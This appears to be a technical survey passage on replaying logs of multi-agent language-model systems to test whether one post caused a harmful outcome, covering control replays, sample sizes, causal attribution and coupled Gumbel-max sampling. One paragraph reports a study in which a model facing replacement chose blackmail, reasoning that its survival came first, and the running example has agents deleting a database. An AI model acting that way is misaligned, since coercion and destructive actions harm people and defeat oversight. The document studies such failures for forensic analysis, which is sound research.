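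*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) extended the approach to web services that send each other requests, a setting closer to a group of agents. In the paper's system, Aire, each service repairs itself and then sends corrections to the others. A correction can replace or delete a past request, add one that the service should have sent, or replace a past response. Recording increased processor use by 19 to 30 percent in one test application. Chandra's thesis, *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* (2013), reports that recovery takes a fraction of the original running time when an attack affected only a few requests.

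Groups of language-model agents lose much of this saving. RETRO can stop early because ordinary programs often produce exactly the same result from a slightly different input, as the lookup of Alice's entry did. A language model with a changed context will usually produce different words, even when the meaning is the same. Its new post changes the input of every agent that reads it, and those agents then write different posts too, so the byte-for-byte comparison rarely stops the changes from spreading. Agents that all read one board are in much the same position as the users of the replaced login program.

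An investigator could have a model judge whether two posts mean the same thing and, if they do, reuse the readers' recorded outputs. This would recover some of the saving, but it assumes that readers do not respond to wording. Chandra and colleagues also rely on exact repetition, showing that Aire's corrections eventually stop if re-execution is deterministic. They make it deterministic by recording and replaying every source of chance.

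Even trivial differences can spread through a replay. When RETRO removed Eve's account and repeated the command that had created Alice's, Alice received a different user number, which would have forced RETRO to re-execute her entire session. Kim and colleagues solved this by trying the original number first. For the same reason, a removal replay should keep the recorded post numbers and timestamps wherever it can.

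The investigator can still avoid re-running the agents that M never reached and the steps that other agents took before they read M. In tests by Yao and colleagues, selective replay recomputed an average of 133 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 1,235 for a complete restart. But half of the turns after the agent read the information were unrelated to it, and the researchers specified which ones.

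### Where the procedure breaks down

**Unlogged channels.** If an agent learned of M through a channel missing from the log, the replay will keep that agent's recorded output and will probably understate M's effect. In tests by Wu and colleagues, two supposedly separate containers joined the same network, which is one such channel. According to Chen and colleagues, a re-run is exact only if the log contains everything that influences later events, except random components that the replay can redraw from the right distribution. They advise assuming that a system has hidden influences unless shown otherwise.

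**New readers.** Without M, agent A might ask on the board whether anyone knows another way to free space, and D might open the board to answer. The original graph has no link from the board to D, because D never read the board in the recorded run. The investigator therefore has to add links as the replay goes on. RETRO likewise adds a dependency if a program looked for a missing file in the original run and the repair has restored that file. It never deletes old dependencies. In ActiveGraph, a component acts whenever a change matches a pattern it watches for, so a new message could set off components that did nothing in the original run.

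**Order and timing.** Agents that work at the same time could have acted in several orders, all consistent with the graph, so Luan and colleagues record the actual order. But removing M may change that order, because A and B may then take longer to decide what to write, and C may open the board before they have posted. In that case, C would delete the database with probability 0.05 instead of 0.21, and the measured effect of M would rise from 0.69 to 0.85.

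The investigator can hold the recorded order fixed, which leaves out any effect M had through timing, or let the agents run at their own pace, which lets server speed on the day of the replay affect the result. Either way, the control replays have to follow the same rule. AgentReplay reduces the effect of server speed by recording how long each tool call took and imposing the same delay. If the agents run on machines without a shared clock, even the recorded order may be incomplete. Aire handles this by placing an added request between two earlier messages that both services have on record.

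**Tool answers.** A re-run agent may make requests that are not in the log, and a recording like agrepl's has no answers to them. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) therefore counts a replay as supported only if the recorded outputs cover everything the alternative decision depends on. That standard would rule out most removal replays, because the agents have to write something new. The other option is to run the tools again. *Proof of Execution* (2026) divides what a run depends on into things that can be recomputed exactly, things that can be replayed from a saved snapshot, and unrecorded randomness, which no replay can reproduce.

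Live services can respond differently to the same request when a run is replayed. In one test by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but refused it in the replay because it had received too many requests. In three of its four benchmarks, CausalFlow, the method for repairing a single agent's run, used a model to predict the outcome of the changed run instead of executing it.

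A tool's recorded answer can be wrong in a replay even if the request is identical. Suppose an agent checks how much disk space is free after C has deleted a database. The recorded answer includes the space freed by the deletion. If C leaves the database alone in the replay, the disk is still full and the recorded answer is wrong. ActiveGraph stores tool answers by the tool's name and arguments, which would not be enough here. A tool's "input" in the comparison has to include the state of the system it reads.

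**Side effects.** A replay of the example must not delete a real database, so the agents have to work on a copy. The copy also needs the effects of every step whose output the investigator reuses. Luan and colleagues note that replaying a recorded success message does not recreate the object that the original action wrote. If D made a backup and the replay only repeats the message "backup complete", C may look for a backup that does not exist and behave differently. The investigator has to repeat such actions in the copy or restore a snapshot that already contains their effects.

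Effects on people are even harder to handle. When a repair changes what a user should have seen on screen, RETRO emails the user a comparison of the two versions. When it cannot repeat a network connection, it prompts the administrator to decide what to do. Neither step shows what the person would have done if they had seen something else. Yao and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee. They leave a person's recorded messages unchanged, even if that person would have written different ones.

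## When the agents' messages were drawn at random

Even an investigator who re-runs every affected agent correctly gets only one new run. The log records one of the many runs that the same agents could have produced, and a removal replay is also a single random draw. In the four-agent example, a replay without M ends without a deletion 79 percent of the time, but so does a control replay, which keeps M on the board, 10 percent of the time, so a single replay in which C doesn't delete the database proves little about M's effect.

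The problem is worse when the event is rare. If agents delete a database in 5 percent of runs, whatever they read on the board, an investigator who picks one of those runs and replays it once without some harmless post will see no deletion 95 percent of the time. The investigator may then conclude that the post caused the original deletion. The recorded run can't serve as the comparison because the investigator picked it for its outcome, so the comparison has to come from control replays.

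### What control replays reveal

An agent often solves a task in one run and fails it in another under identical conditions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, with ten runs per problem for each setup. One agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34 percent of the problems on average. Five attempts at the same problem included both successes and failures 37 percent of the time. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

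With that much variation, a single changed outcome is weak evidence. In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of 141 wrong or missing answers by a science agent. They replaced a false claim in the agent's run with a correct one and re-ran the rest. If the new answer was right, they called that claim the root cause. Otherwise they tried other claims until one worked or the attempts ran out. They found a cause for 65 of the failures, but their procedure doesn't include re-running the agent with nothing changed. If an unedited rerun succeeded 10 percent of the time, five edits that had no effect would still produce at least one right answer in 41 percent of cases. Some of the 65 causes are probably real, since the edits corrected actual errors, but nobody can tell how many without controls.

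Control replays also have to restore the agents in the same way as the removal replays. Removing M forces the model to process all the later text again, so the control replays should reprocess that text too. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, estimated how much single tokens in a model's solution to a math problem affected whether the answer was right. Sending the same batch of requests twice, with the same random seeds, changed the sign of 9 to 23 percent of the estimates, counting changes to or from zero. When the server had to process the earlier text again instead of loading it from its cache, 34 to 49 percent of the estimates differed from the original ones. Both figures fell to zero when Matteson used software whose arithmetic does not depend on how the server groups requests. The errors seemed to cancel out on average, so they matter most for conclusions drawn from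 a few replays.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that many reruns can give a different picture from a single log. The researchers took runs in which a model, facing replacement in a fictional company, decided to blackmail someone, and re-ran the model 100 times from each sentence of its written reasoning. Removing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, even though such sentences look like a motive.

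The researchers also found that after a sentence was removed, the model often expressed its idea again, so they measured the sentence's effect using only the reruns in which the idea never came back. In the example, this method would count only the replays without M in which neither A nor B proposes a deletion. That gives the same inflated effect, 0.85, as deleting their replies along with M, so an investigator testing M has to count all the replays.

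### How many replays

Let p₁ be the chance of the event in a control replay and p₀ the chance in a removal replay. A standard formula gives the number of replays of each kind needed to detect the difference:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₀(1 - p₀)] / (p₁ - p₀)²
```

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when there is no real difference, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size.

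| Chance of the event with the post | Chance without it | Replays needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.21 | about 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | about 30 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | about 200 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | about 680 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | about 280 |

The top row is the four-agent example. The formula gives only five replays there, but it relies on an approximation that fails for such small numbers. An exact calculation shows that ten replays of each kind detect the difference slightly more than 80 percent of the time. The second row is the version with ten readers instead of two. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of replays needed.

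The investigator should report the difference with an interval, because ten replays of each kind can be enough to show that M mattered but too few to show how much. If C deletes the database in nine of ten control replays and two of ten removal replays, the difference is 0.70, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.27 to 0.87. With 90 and 21 deletions in 100 replays each, the interval narrows to between 0.57 and 0.77. If C deleted the database in nine of ten control replays and eight of ten removal replays, the interval would run from −0.24 to 0.42, so ten replays of each kind cannot show that a post was harmless.

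An investigator who tests 20 harmless posts at the 5 percent level should expect about one false alarm, and should repeat the test with new replays for any post that appears to have an effect. Replays with nothing removed also differ from one another, and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* recommends reporting no effect smaller than those differences.

### One replay is one observation

The agents in a replay read each other's messages, so a few early posts can sway the whole group. Even when hundreds of agents take part, they shouldn't be counted as separate data points. Suppose 500 of 700 agents join an attack in one control replay, and 300 do in one removal replay. A test that treated the agents as independent would find this difference very unlikely to be due to chance, even though a second control replay might also end with 300.

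Identical groups differed in this way in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, even though each world contained 720 agents. Later choices within a world did not reliably correct the effects of chance early on. In an earlier experiment with people, choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups. In the models' worlds, the average movement was close to zero when the list put popular songs first. The people had a somewhat different task, which may explain part of the contrast.

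Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, the factor by which treating the members of a group as independent overstates the amount of data:

```
design effect = 1 + (k - 1) × ρ
```

Here k is the number of agents in a replay and ρ is the correlation between agents in the same replay. Zheng and colleagues estimated ρ at between −0.08 and 0.13 in groups of eight, which gives a design effect of up to 1.9. With a correlation of 0.13, a group of 700 would have a design effect of about 91 and provide about as much information as eight independent agents. Adding more agents would provide little more information. The correlation on a message board could be higher or lower, and the investigator needs several replays of the same kind to estimate it.

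The safe procedure is to reduce each replay to one number, such as the share of agents that joined, and compare those numbers. With three control replays and three removal replays, the six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every control replay has more participants than every removal replay, a split that complete, in either direction, would happen by chance 2 times in 20, or 10 percent of the time. Three replays of each kind therefore cannot reach significance at the 5 percent level, however many agents each contains. Four of each kind can, because eight results can be divided in 70 ways, which lowers the chance to 2 in 70, or about 3 percent.

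For a number that varies between replays, the sample size depends on the standard deviation σ between replays and the difference δ to be detected:

```
n = 16 × (σ / δ)²
```

If control replays typically differ from their average by 150 participants and M adds 100, the investigator needs about 36 replays of each kind. The average may also hide part of the effect. For example, an attack might have about 300 participants in every replay without M, but either 50 or 550 with it. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 runs of one simulated forum and treats the variation between runs as part of the result.

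### How small differences grow or die out

The number of replays needed depends on what the agents do with small differences. In a chain where each agent passes on a fraction b of any difference in what it reads, the difference left after n agents is

```
difference after n agents = bⁿ × original difference
```

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measured b for the values that agents express. It made an agent's peers endorse or reject a value such as detachment, and scored how far the agent's answers moved. For three values chosen to represent strong, medium and weak influence, b was 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. The formula predicts that 90, 7 and 0.2 percent of the original difference, respectively, remains after five agents. *ValueFlow* also arranged agents in layers of five, with each layer reading the one before. There, the difference likewise persisted where b was high and faded within a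 few rounds where it was low.

This calculation suits agents that average what they read. Agent C instead acts on any single post that proposes a deletion, and one post can have many such readers. If each changed post changes r later posts on average, the expected number of changed posts after ten steps is r¹⁰. That is about 0.1 for r = 0.8 and 29 for r = 1.4. In a group of 700 agents that all read one another, r exceeds 1 if a changed post has more than a 1 in 699 chance of altering each reader's next post. The growth stops only when most of the group has changed. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) gives a general version of this threshold for false claims. It represents the agents' influence on each other as a matrix, and errors fade if the matrix's spectral radius, its long-run growth factor per round, is below 1.

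In experiments, interaction between agents can either enlarge or reduce the effect of a changed input. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, described the same personality to an agent in two formats and had it play a repeated game. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the change of format shifted GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points. When two copies of the model played each other, the change lowered the rate from 98 to 23 percent. Interaction also enlarged the shift for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it slightly for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers ran 30 games per condition and counted each game as one observation.

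In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), by contrast, unrelated passages inserted into the agents' prompts during 200 rounds of conversation changed the conversation's course only temporarily. This result comes from three runs. The passages also never entered the agents' stored memories, so a post that stays on a board could have a more lasting effect.

A replay can end the same way as the log even when almost every sentence is different. It can also differ by only one word at first and end with an attack that never happened in the log. The only way to find out which is typical for a given group of agents is to run repeated control replays.

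### Causal Agent Replay

So far the investigator has known which post to test. Shah designed *Causal Agent Replay* for the case where an agent has failed and nobody knows which step was responsible. The method divides a run into steps, each with a context, an action and an observation, and a function chosen by the user scores the outcome from 0 to 1. The investigator can intervene at any step in five ways:

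- **Resample the action:** the model chooses again from the same context.
- **Force the action:** the investigator decides what the agent does.
- **Replace the observation:** the agent receives a different tool result.
- **Edit the context:** the agent sees a different history, for instance one without M.
- **Change the model:** another model takes over from that step on.

After any of these, the agent decides all later steps anew, and the method repeats this many times.

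Shah searches for the responsible step by resampling, which changes only the draw. For each step in turn, the method keeps everything before that step as recorded, resamples the step, and compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded run's outcome. It reports an interval for the difference and a Wilson interval for the share, which remains reliable when the share is close to 0 or 1.

However, resampling an early step also redraws every later one. In Shah's refund example, suppose the agent decides to issue the refund in 60 percent of reruns. Resampling the decision lowers the refund rate from 100 to 60 percent. Resampling the earlier order lookup lowers it by just as much, because the agent then makes the decision again. The lookup therefore seems as important as the decision, even though it had no influence on what the agent decided.

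Shah handles this with a point-of-commitment rule, which places the cause at the latest step whose interval for the effect excludes zero. This is the last step at which deciding again could still have prevented the failure. In the refund example, that step is the decision, because the agent issues the refund almost automatically afterwards.

Shah tested the method on artificial models with known causes. In a three-step model where the middle step determined the outcome, the rule picked that step. In another model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and the effects of the individual steps added up to more than the true total. For such cases, the tool also computes Shapley values, which divide the credit among the steps. Shah did not test the rule on real failures with a known cause.

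*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* applies the rule to another artificial chain, in which each of four steps produces a 0 or a 1. Step 2 retrieves information, and step 4 acts on it, copying step 2's value 90 percent of the time. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4, and steps 1 and 3 have no influence. In the recorded run, steps 2 and 4 both produced a 1, so the outcome was 1.

| Step | Role | Average outcome if redrawn from here | Change from the recorded run | Change from replays that keep this step |
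|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No influence | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Retrieves the information | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 3 | No influence | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | Acts on the information | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Measured against the recorded run, step 1 has the same effect as step 2, which determines most of the outcome. The point-of-commitment rule identified step 4 in all 60 of the paper's recorded runs, while an alternative measure that reuses the original random draws identified step 2 in 52 of them. The paper does not call the rule wrong, because the outcome became final at step 4, even though most of the difference arose at step 2.

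But someone who wants to prevent a repetition will usually care more about step 2. Running more replays can also, alone, make the rule select a later step. If the agent in the refund example failed to carry out its decision 2 percent of the time, enough replays would make that small effect distinguishable from zero. The rule would then select the step that issued the refund, which is the mistake it was supposed to avoid. Requiring a minimum effect size would help.

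Control replays are another solution, shown in the last column of the table. To measure the effect of step 2, the investigator compares replays that redraw everything from step 2 on with replays that keep step 2 and redraw everything after it. Both sets redraw steps 3 and 4, so chance differences in those steps cancel out on average, and steps without influence get an effect of zero. This takes little extra work, because the replays that start at step 3 also serve as the controls for step 2. Macar and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find which sentences changed a model's decision about a job applicant.

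An action can have a measured effect of zero even if the outcome depended on it. This happens when the model always takes the same action in a given context, because resampling then never changes it. To learn anything about such a step, the investigator has to force a different action or change what the agent read.

### When several agents act at once

The point-of-commitment rule assumes that steps happen one after another. Agents on a message board often work at the same time, so there may be no single latest step. Suppose, in a variant of the example, that C deletes the database only if A and B both propose it. Each proposes it with probability 0.8, without reading the other's post, and A happens to post a minute before B.

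If the investigator treats the log as a single sequence, resampling A's post also redraws B's later one, and both agents propose the deletion in 64 percent of replays. When only B's post is resampled, both propose it in 80 percent. The rule selects B because B posted last, so it would have selected A if the server had answered B first.

Using the graph of who read what to decide which agents to re-run removes this accident. Only agents that had read A's post would run again after A, so resampling either agent gives 80 percent, and the rule returns both. But if one proposal is enough for C, this version has the stale-copy problem. When one agent is resampled, the other's recorded proposal stays on the board, so neither agent seems to matter. If each agent would repeat its proposal only half the time, redrawing both together would prevent a quarter of the deletions.

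An investigator testing only one chosen message doesn't need the rule. C3, a method described in the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), keeps the history before one agent's decision fixed, samples alternative messages from that agent, and compares what follows each one. Removal replays with controls make the same kind of comparison.

To search a whole group's log, the investigator can restart all the agents together at successive moments. In the original four-agent example, suppose again that M's author would have written a harmless post half the time. C then deletes the database in 56 percent of replays that start just before M's author writes, and in 90 percent of those that start just after. The figure stays at 90 percent after A and B have posted and reaches 100 percent once C has acted. Given enough replays, an investigator using Shah's rule would pick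 C's action, but the largest increase comes when M appears. This method only identifies a moment, so if several agents posted between two restarts, the investigator still has to remove their posts separately and together to find out which mattered.

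## Using the same random draws in both versions

Removal and control replays show how much post M raises the risk that agent C deletes the database. In the four-agent example, the risk is 90 percent with M and 21 percent without it. An investigator, or a court deciding who should pay for the lost data, may also want to know whether the deletion in the log would have happened without M.

Rates alone cannot show whether an input affected an agent's choice in a given run, because different ways of choosing can produce the same rates. Suppose that an agent proposes a deletion in half of all runs, whether or not a certain post is on the board. The post may never have influenced the agent, or it may have reversed the agent's choice in every run. To tell these apart, we need to know what the agent would have done without the post but with the same random draws.

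A coupled replay reuses the random draws from the original run. In the example's equations, it changes m from 1 to 0 and keeps the values of u_A, u_B and u_C that produced the log.

### The Gumbel-max method

The sampler is the software that picks each next word from the probabilities a language model has computed. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a sampler that keeps chance apart from the probabilities:

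1. Take the logarithm of each word's probability as its score.
2. Draw a random number for each word, its noise, from the Gumbel distribution. (If r is a random number between 0 and 1, −ln(−ln r) is such a draw.)
3. Add each word's noise to its score and pick the word with the largest total.

```
next word = the word w with the largest  ln p(w) + noise(w)
```

This method picks each word with exactly the probability the model gives it. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) notes that PyTorch, a widely used programming library, samples this way by default. In a coupled replay, the model computes new probabilities from the changed context, and the sampler adds the old noise to them.

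Suppose that A's choice comes down to one word, "delete" or "compress". With M on the board, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the scores are −0.22 and −1.61. Without M, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, and the scores are −2.30 and −0.11. Here are two runs in which A wrote "delete":

| Noise ("delete", "compress") | Totals with M | Word with M | Totals without M | Word without M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
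| 0.37, 0.09 | 0.15, −1.52 | delete | −1.93, −0.02 | compress |
| 2.97, 0.09 | 2.75, −1.52 | delete | 0.67, −0.02 | delete |

With noise of 0.37, "delete" won only because M had made it likely, but with noise of 2.97 it would have won even without M. Of the runs in which A writes "delete" with M on the board, one in eight has noise that would also have produced "delete" without M, since 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125.

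The method has a property called counterfactual stability. A word w can replace the recorded word v only if the change raised w's probability by a larger factor than v's:

```
p_new(w) / p_old(w)  >  p_new(v) / p_old(v)
```

If removing M made "delete" more likely and "compress" less likely, A would therefore still write "delete". This guarantee can fail when the server samples only from the most likely words, as many servers do.

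Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator before each word and regenerate the noise from it. Storing the noise would take a lot of space, because there is one number for every word in the vocabulary at every step. The seed alone is not enough for a replay that starts in the middle of a text, because the generator would restart with the noise for the first word.

### Inferring noise that nobody recorded

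Most logs contain the text but not the generator's states. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, show how to draw noise that is consistent with a recorded text. The investigator gives the model the recorded context and, for each word in turn:

1. computes the scores of all possible words;
2. draws a total for the recorded word from the distribution that the largest total follows;
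3. draws a total for every other word from its own distribution, cut off so that it stays below the recorded word's total;
4. subtracts the scores from the totals, which leaves the noise.

This gives one plausible set of noise values, not the set the server used. The investigator therefore repeats the procedure and reports how often each outcome occurs. In the two-word example, the agent would still write "delete" after M is removed in one of every eight sets on average. If the replay runs past the end of the recorded text, the investigator draws new noise for the remaining words.

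By construction, inferred noise reproduces the recorded text when nothing has changed, as long as the model computes the same scores both times. But the method needs the scores of every possible word, so the investigator must be able to run the model or get its probabilities from the provider.

### How far coupled texts stay alike

In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a magical island and ends up losing everyone she loves. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new random draws, the story diverged within a few words. With the original draws, the next two sentences stayed almost the same, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Deleting "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story.

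They also had the models answer 2,000 questions from real users. They replaced one word in the first half of each answer and regenerated everything after it, and separately did the same with a word in the second half. On both models tested, the new text was closer to the original when they reused the old noise than when they used fresh noise.

Ravfogel and colleagues kept the noise fixed and changed the model instead. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated sentences that had nothing to do with the Louvre. About 10 to 15 percent of the text changed, and their other kinds of edit changed more. When the sentence was about the Louvre, details besides the city changed too. In one case, the founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. They attribute such drift partly to small differences in word choice that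 accumulate as the model writes.

Coupled replays can also separate direct from total effects. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent census records, then changed a person's sex and regenerated the income. Keeping the person's other recorded attributes gave the direct effect, and regenerating the attributes between sex and income gave the total effect. By both measures, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. Median income in the original records was the same for both sexes.

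### What the log leaves open

In the log of the four-agent example, A and B both proposed the deletion and C carried it out. We can treat each agent's choice as one draw between two outcomes, such as "delete" and "compress". Would C still have deleted the database without M?

Under the Gumbel-max coupling, A's proposal survives with probability 0.125, and so does B's. At least one survives with probability 1 − 0.875² = 0.234. In that case C still deletes, because a single proposal on the board leaves its chance of deleting at 0.9. If neither survives, C's chance falls from 0.9 to 0.05, so the recorded deletion survives with probability 0.05 / 0.9 = 0.056. Altogether:

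```
P(C still deletes without M, given the log) = 0.234 + 0.766 × 0.056 = 0.277
```

This is higher than the 0.21 of an ordinary removal replay because the log contains information about the agents' random draws. All three agents took the harmful action, so their draws probably favored it.

Other couplings fit the same probabilities and give lower answers. Under the second function for A discussed earlier, A proposes the deletion without M only on draws that would have kept it silent with M, so it would repeat none of its recorded proposals. The same could be true of B. C deletes the database in 5 percent of runs when there is no proposal, and those draws could all fall within the 10 percent on which it spares the database when there is one, so C might not repeat its recorded deletions either. The answer would then be 0. If the agents' draws are independent, the answer can't exceed 0.277,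 because the Gumbel-max coupling already gives two-way choices the greatest possible overlap.

The possible answers therefore range from 0 to 0.277, and neither the log nor any number of ordinary replays can narrow that range. It is still useful here because, if the stipulated probabilities are right, there is at least a 72 percent chance that this deletion would not have happened without M, whichever coupling is correct. For the post that leaves an agent's rate at one half, the corresponding range is 0 to 100 percent, so the investigator learns nothing about the individual run.

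With more than two words, the answer can depend on details of the sampler that have no effect on how often the model does anything. An older kind of sampler lays the words' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the word on which a single random number lands. Suppose that the words are "compress", "delete" and "wait", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 with M, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 without it. The probability of "delete" never changes. Yet removing M would replace a recorded "delete" this often:

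| Sampler | Share of recorded "delete" choices that change |
|---|---|
| One draw, words in the order delete, compress, wait | 0 |
| One draw, words in the order compress, delete, wait | 1/2 |
| Gumbel-max | 1/6 |

Ravfogel and colleagues reject the single-draw sampler for counterfactual questions because it depends on an arbitrary ordering of the words. They consider samplers that add independent noise from one distribution to each word's score and pick the word with the largest total. They prove that, with more than two words, only Gumbel noise gives the model's probabilities. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this form of sampler in 1927 as a model of human choice. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on precedent in choosing it, and that other samplers also satisfy counterfactual stability.

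For a language model, unlike a person, an investigator can look up which sampler the server used. If the server also saved the states of its random number generator, a coupled replay can show what that software would have done without M. But another server running the same model with a different sampler could have given the opposite answer, so the replay is a weak basis for blaming M. An investigator who reports a coupled result should name the sampler and give the range of results that other couplings allow.

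### Saving replays by sharing luck

Coupling has a less controversial use in estimating M's average effect. The investigator gives a control replay and a removal replay the same new draws and takes the difference between their outcomes, then repeats this with other draws. The average difference is the same as without coupling, whatever the sampler, but it may vary less:

```
var(X - Y) = var(X) + var(Y) - 2 × cov(X, Y)
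```

Here X and Y are the outcomes of the two replays. Using the same random draws tends to make them rise and fall together, which increases the covariance and reduces the variance of the difference. This coupling saves the most replays when the effect is small. To detect a fall in the deletion rate from 90 to 85 percent, an investigator needs about 680 uncoupled replays with M and another 680 without it. If every draw that led to a deletion without M also led to one with M, about 150 coupled pairs would be enough. For a fall from 90 to 21 percent, coupling would save few replays.

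Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured how much coupling reduces the number of answers needed to compare language models on the same questions. The reduction was 40 percent for two Llama models of different sizes, up to 75 percent for more similar models, and zero for models that differed greatly. They also found that coupling can change how often one model beats another, even with unlimited data. Likewise, the share of replay pairs that end differently depends on the coupling, so an investigator should not report that share as M's effect.

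### A separate stream for every agent and event

With many agents, using the same seed in both versions is not enough to give each agent the same random draws. Programs usually take all their random numbers from one generator, in order. If A's new post is one word longer than the recorded one, A uses an extra set of draws, and every agent after it gets draws that were used for something else in the recorded run. Their behavior may then change for reasons unrelated to M.

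Researchers who simulate epidemics have the same problem and address it with common random numbers. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) give each kind of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected, its own stream of random numbers. At each time step, every stream jumps to a position that depends only on the step. Each person always takes the number in their own fixed slot, so an extra birth or infection doesn't change anyone else's draws. A newborn's slot comes from a draw in a parent's slot, so the same child gets the same slot in both simulations.

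For AI agents, the replay software could derive the random noise for each word from the agent's name, the event it is responding to and the word's position in the reply. Word 12 of agent B's reply to the disk-space warning would then get the same noise in both versions, however much agent A had written. Deriving the noise from a count of the agent's turns would work less well, because one extra tool call would shift the count for all its later turns. A post that exists only in the replay could take its random stream from its author.

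Using the same random draws saves fewer runs as the change affects more of the population. In a simulation of a program to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth, where people did not infect each other, Klein and colleagues needed 38 times fewer runs when the program reached 10 percent of women and 3 times fewer when it reached 90 percent. In a simulation of HIV prevention, where the program's effects could spread through infections, they needed 24 times fewer runs to estimate infections averted after 5 years, 2.3 times fewer after 20 and 1.4 times fewer after 50, by which time the program had affected most of the population.

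Coupling can weaken far sooner in written text. Suppose A originally wrote "We should delete the old database", but its new post begins "We should probably". The noise that favored "delete" as the third word is now used where A writes "probably", and every later word gets noise that was first used at a different point in the sentence. Even without this shift, sharing noise does little to keep the texts similar once the model is choosing among different words. After the texts diverge, the rest of A's post is close to a fresh draw, and so are the replies to it. The chance that C still deletes the database would then probably be close to 0.21, the chance in an ordinary removal replay.

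The first word that differs between the runs is still informative. If the runs were otherwise identical, removing M caused that change. We can't conclude this from an uncoupled replay.

### Checking that a restored run matches the original

A coupled replay also has to restore every source of chance outside the models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that one is easy to miss. They ran a fixed script in place of a model in a test environment where tools fail at random. They took snapshots at 24 points, restored each one five times, and compared what happened next with the original run.

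The five restored copies matched each other at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5 percent of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots were byte-for-byte identical but lacked the random number generator's position, so every copy started from the beginning of the random stream and got the same wrong sequence of tool failures. When the researchers also saved and restored this position, the restored runs matched the original at all 24 points.

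Comparing restored copies with each other would never have revealed the error. Comparing final results would not have revealed it either, because the script retried failed tools until they worked and earned the same final grade every time. With a real model, a different sequence of failures could change what the agent decides, but the experiment did not test this. The error also matters when the goal is only to estimate rates, because five copies that start from the same position repeat one set of tool failures and so are not five independent replays.

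Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask researchers to publish a replay certificate before interpreting any replay. For claims about what would have happened in one particular run, researchers would report how often restored runs with nothing changed exactly match a separately executed reference, either the live run or a run rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps. For claims about rates, researchers would show that restored and live runs have the same distribution of outcomes, within a margin set in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measurement reported for any of the methods they reviewed, including Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* and *CausalFlow*.

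### Why hosted models differ, and what it costs to stop them

Even with the same random draws, a model on a shared server may not repeat its output. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a model hosted by another company, and none of four repeated calls produced the same text. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls did. They could not rule out that the hosted service had ignored the seed.

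Rounding is a common cause of differences between runs. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how batch size determines the way the hardware splits up its sums. The hardware may add four numbers in two pairs when it processes a request alone, but one after another when the same request is in a larger batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which follows work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, names varying batch sizes as the largest source of differences between runs. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab as saying that servers without graphics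 processors have the problem too.

The tiny differences matter only when two words have nearly equal totals. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer 350 requests one at a time and then in changing batches. Typically, hundreds of words matched before the two answers first differed, and some answers of 512 tokens matched completely. After that point, most answers had almost no further runs of matching words.

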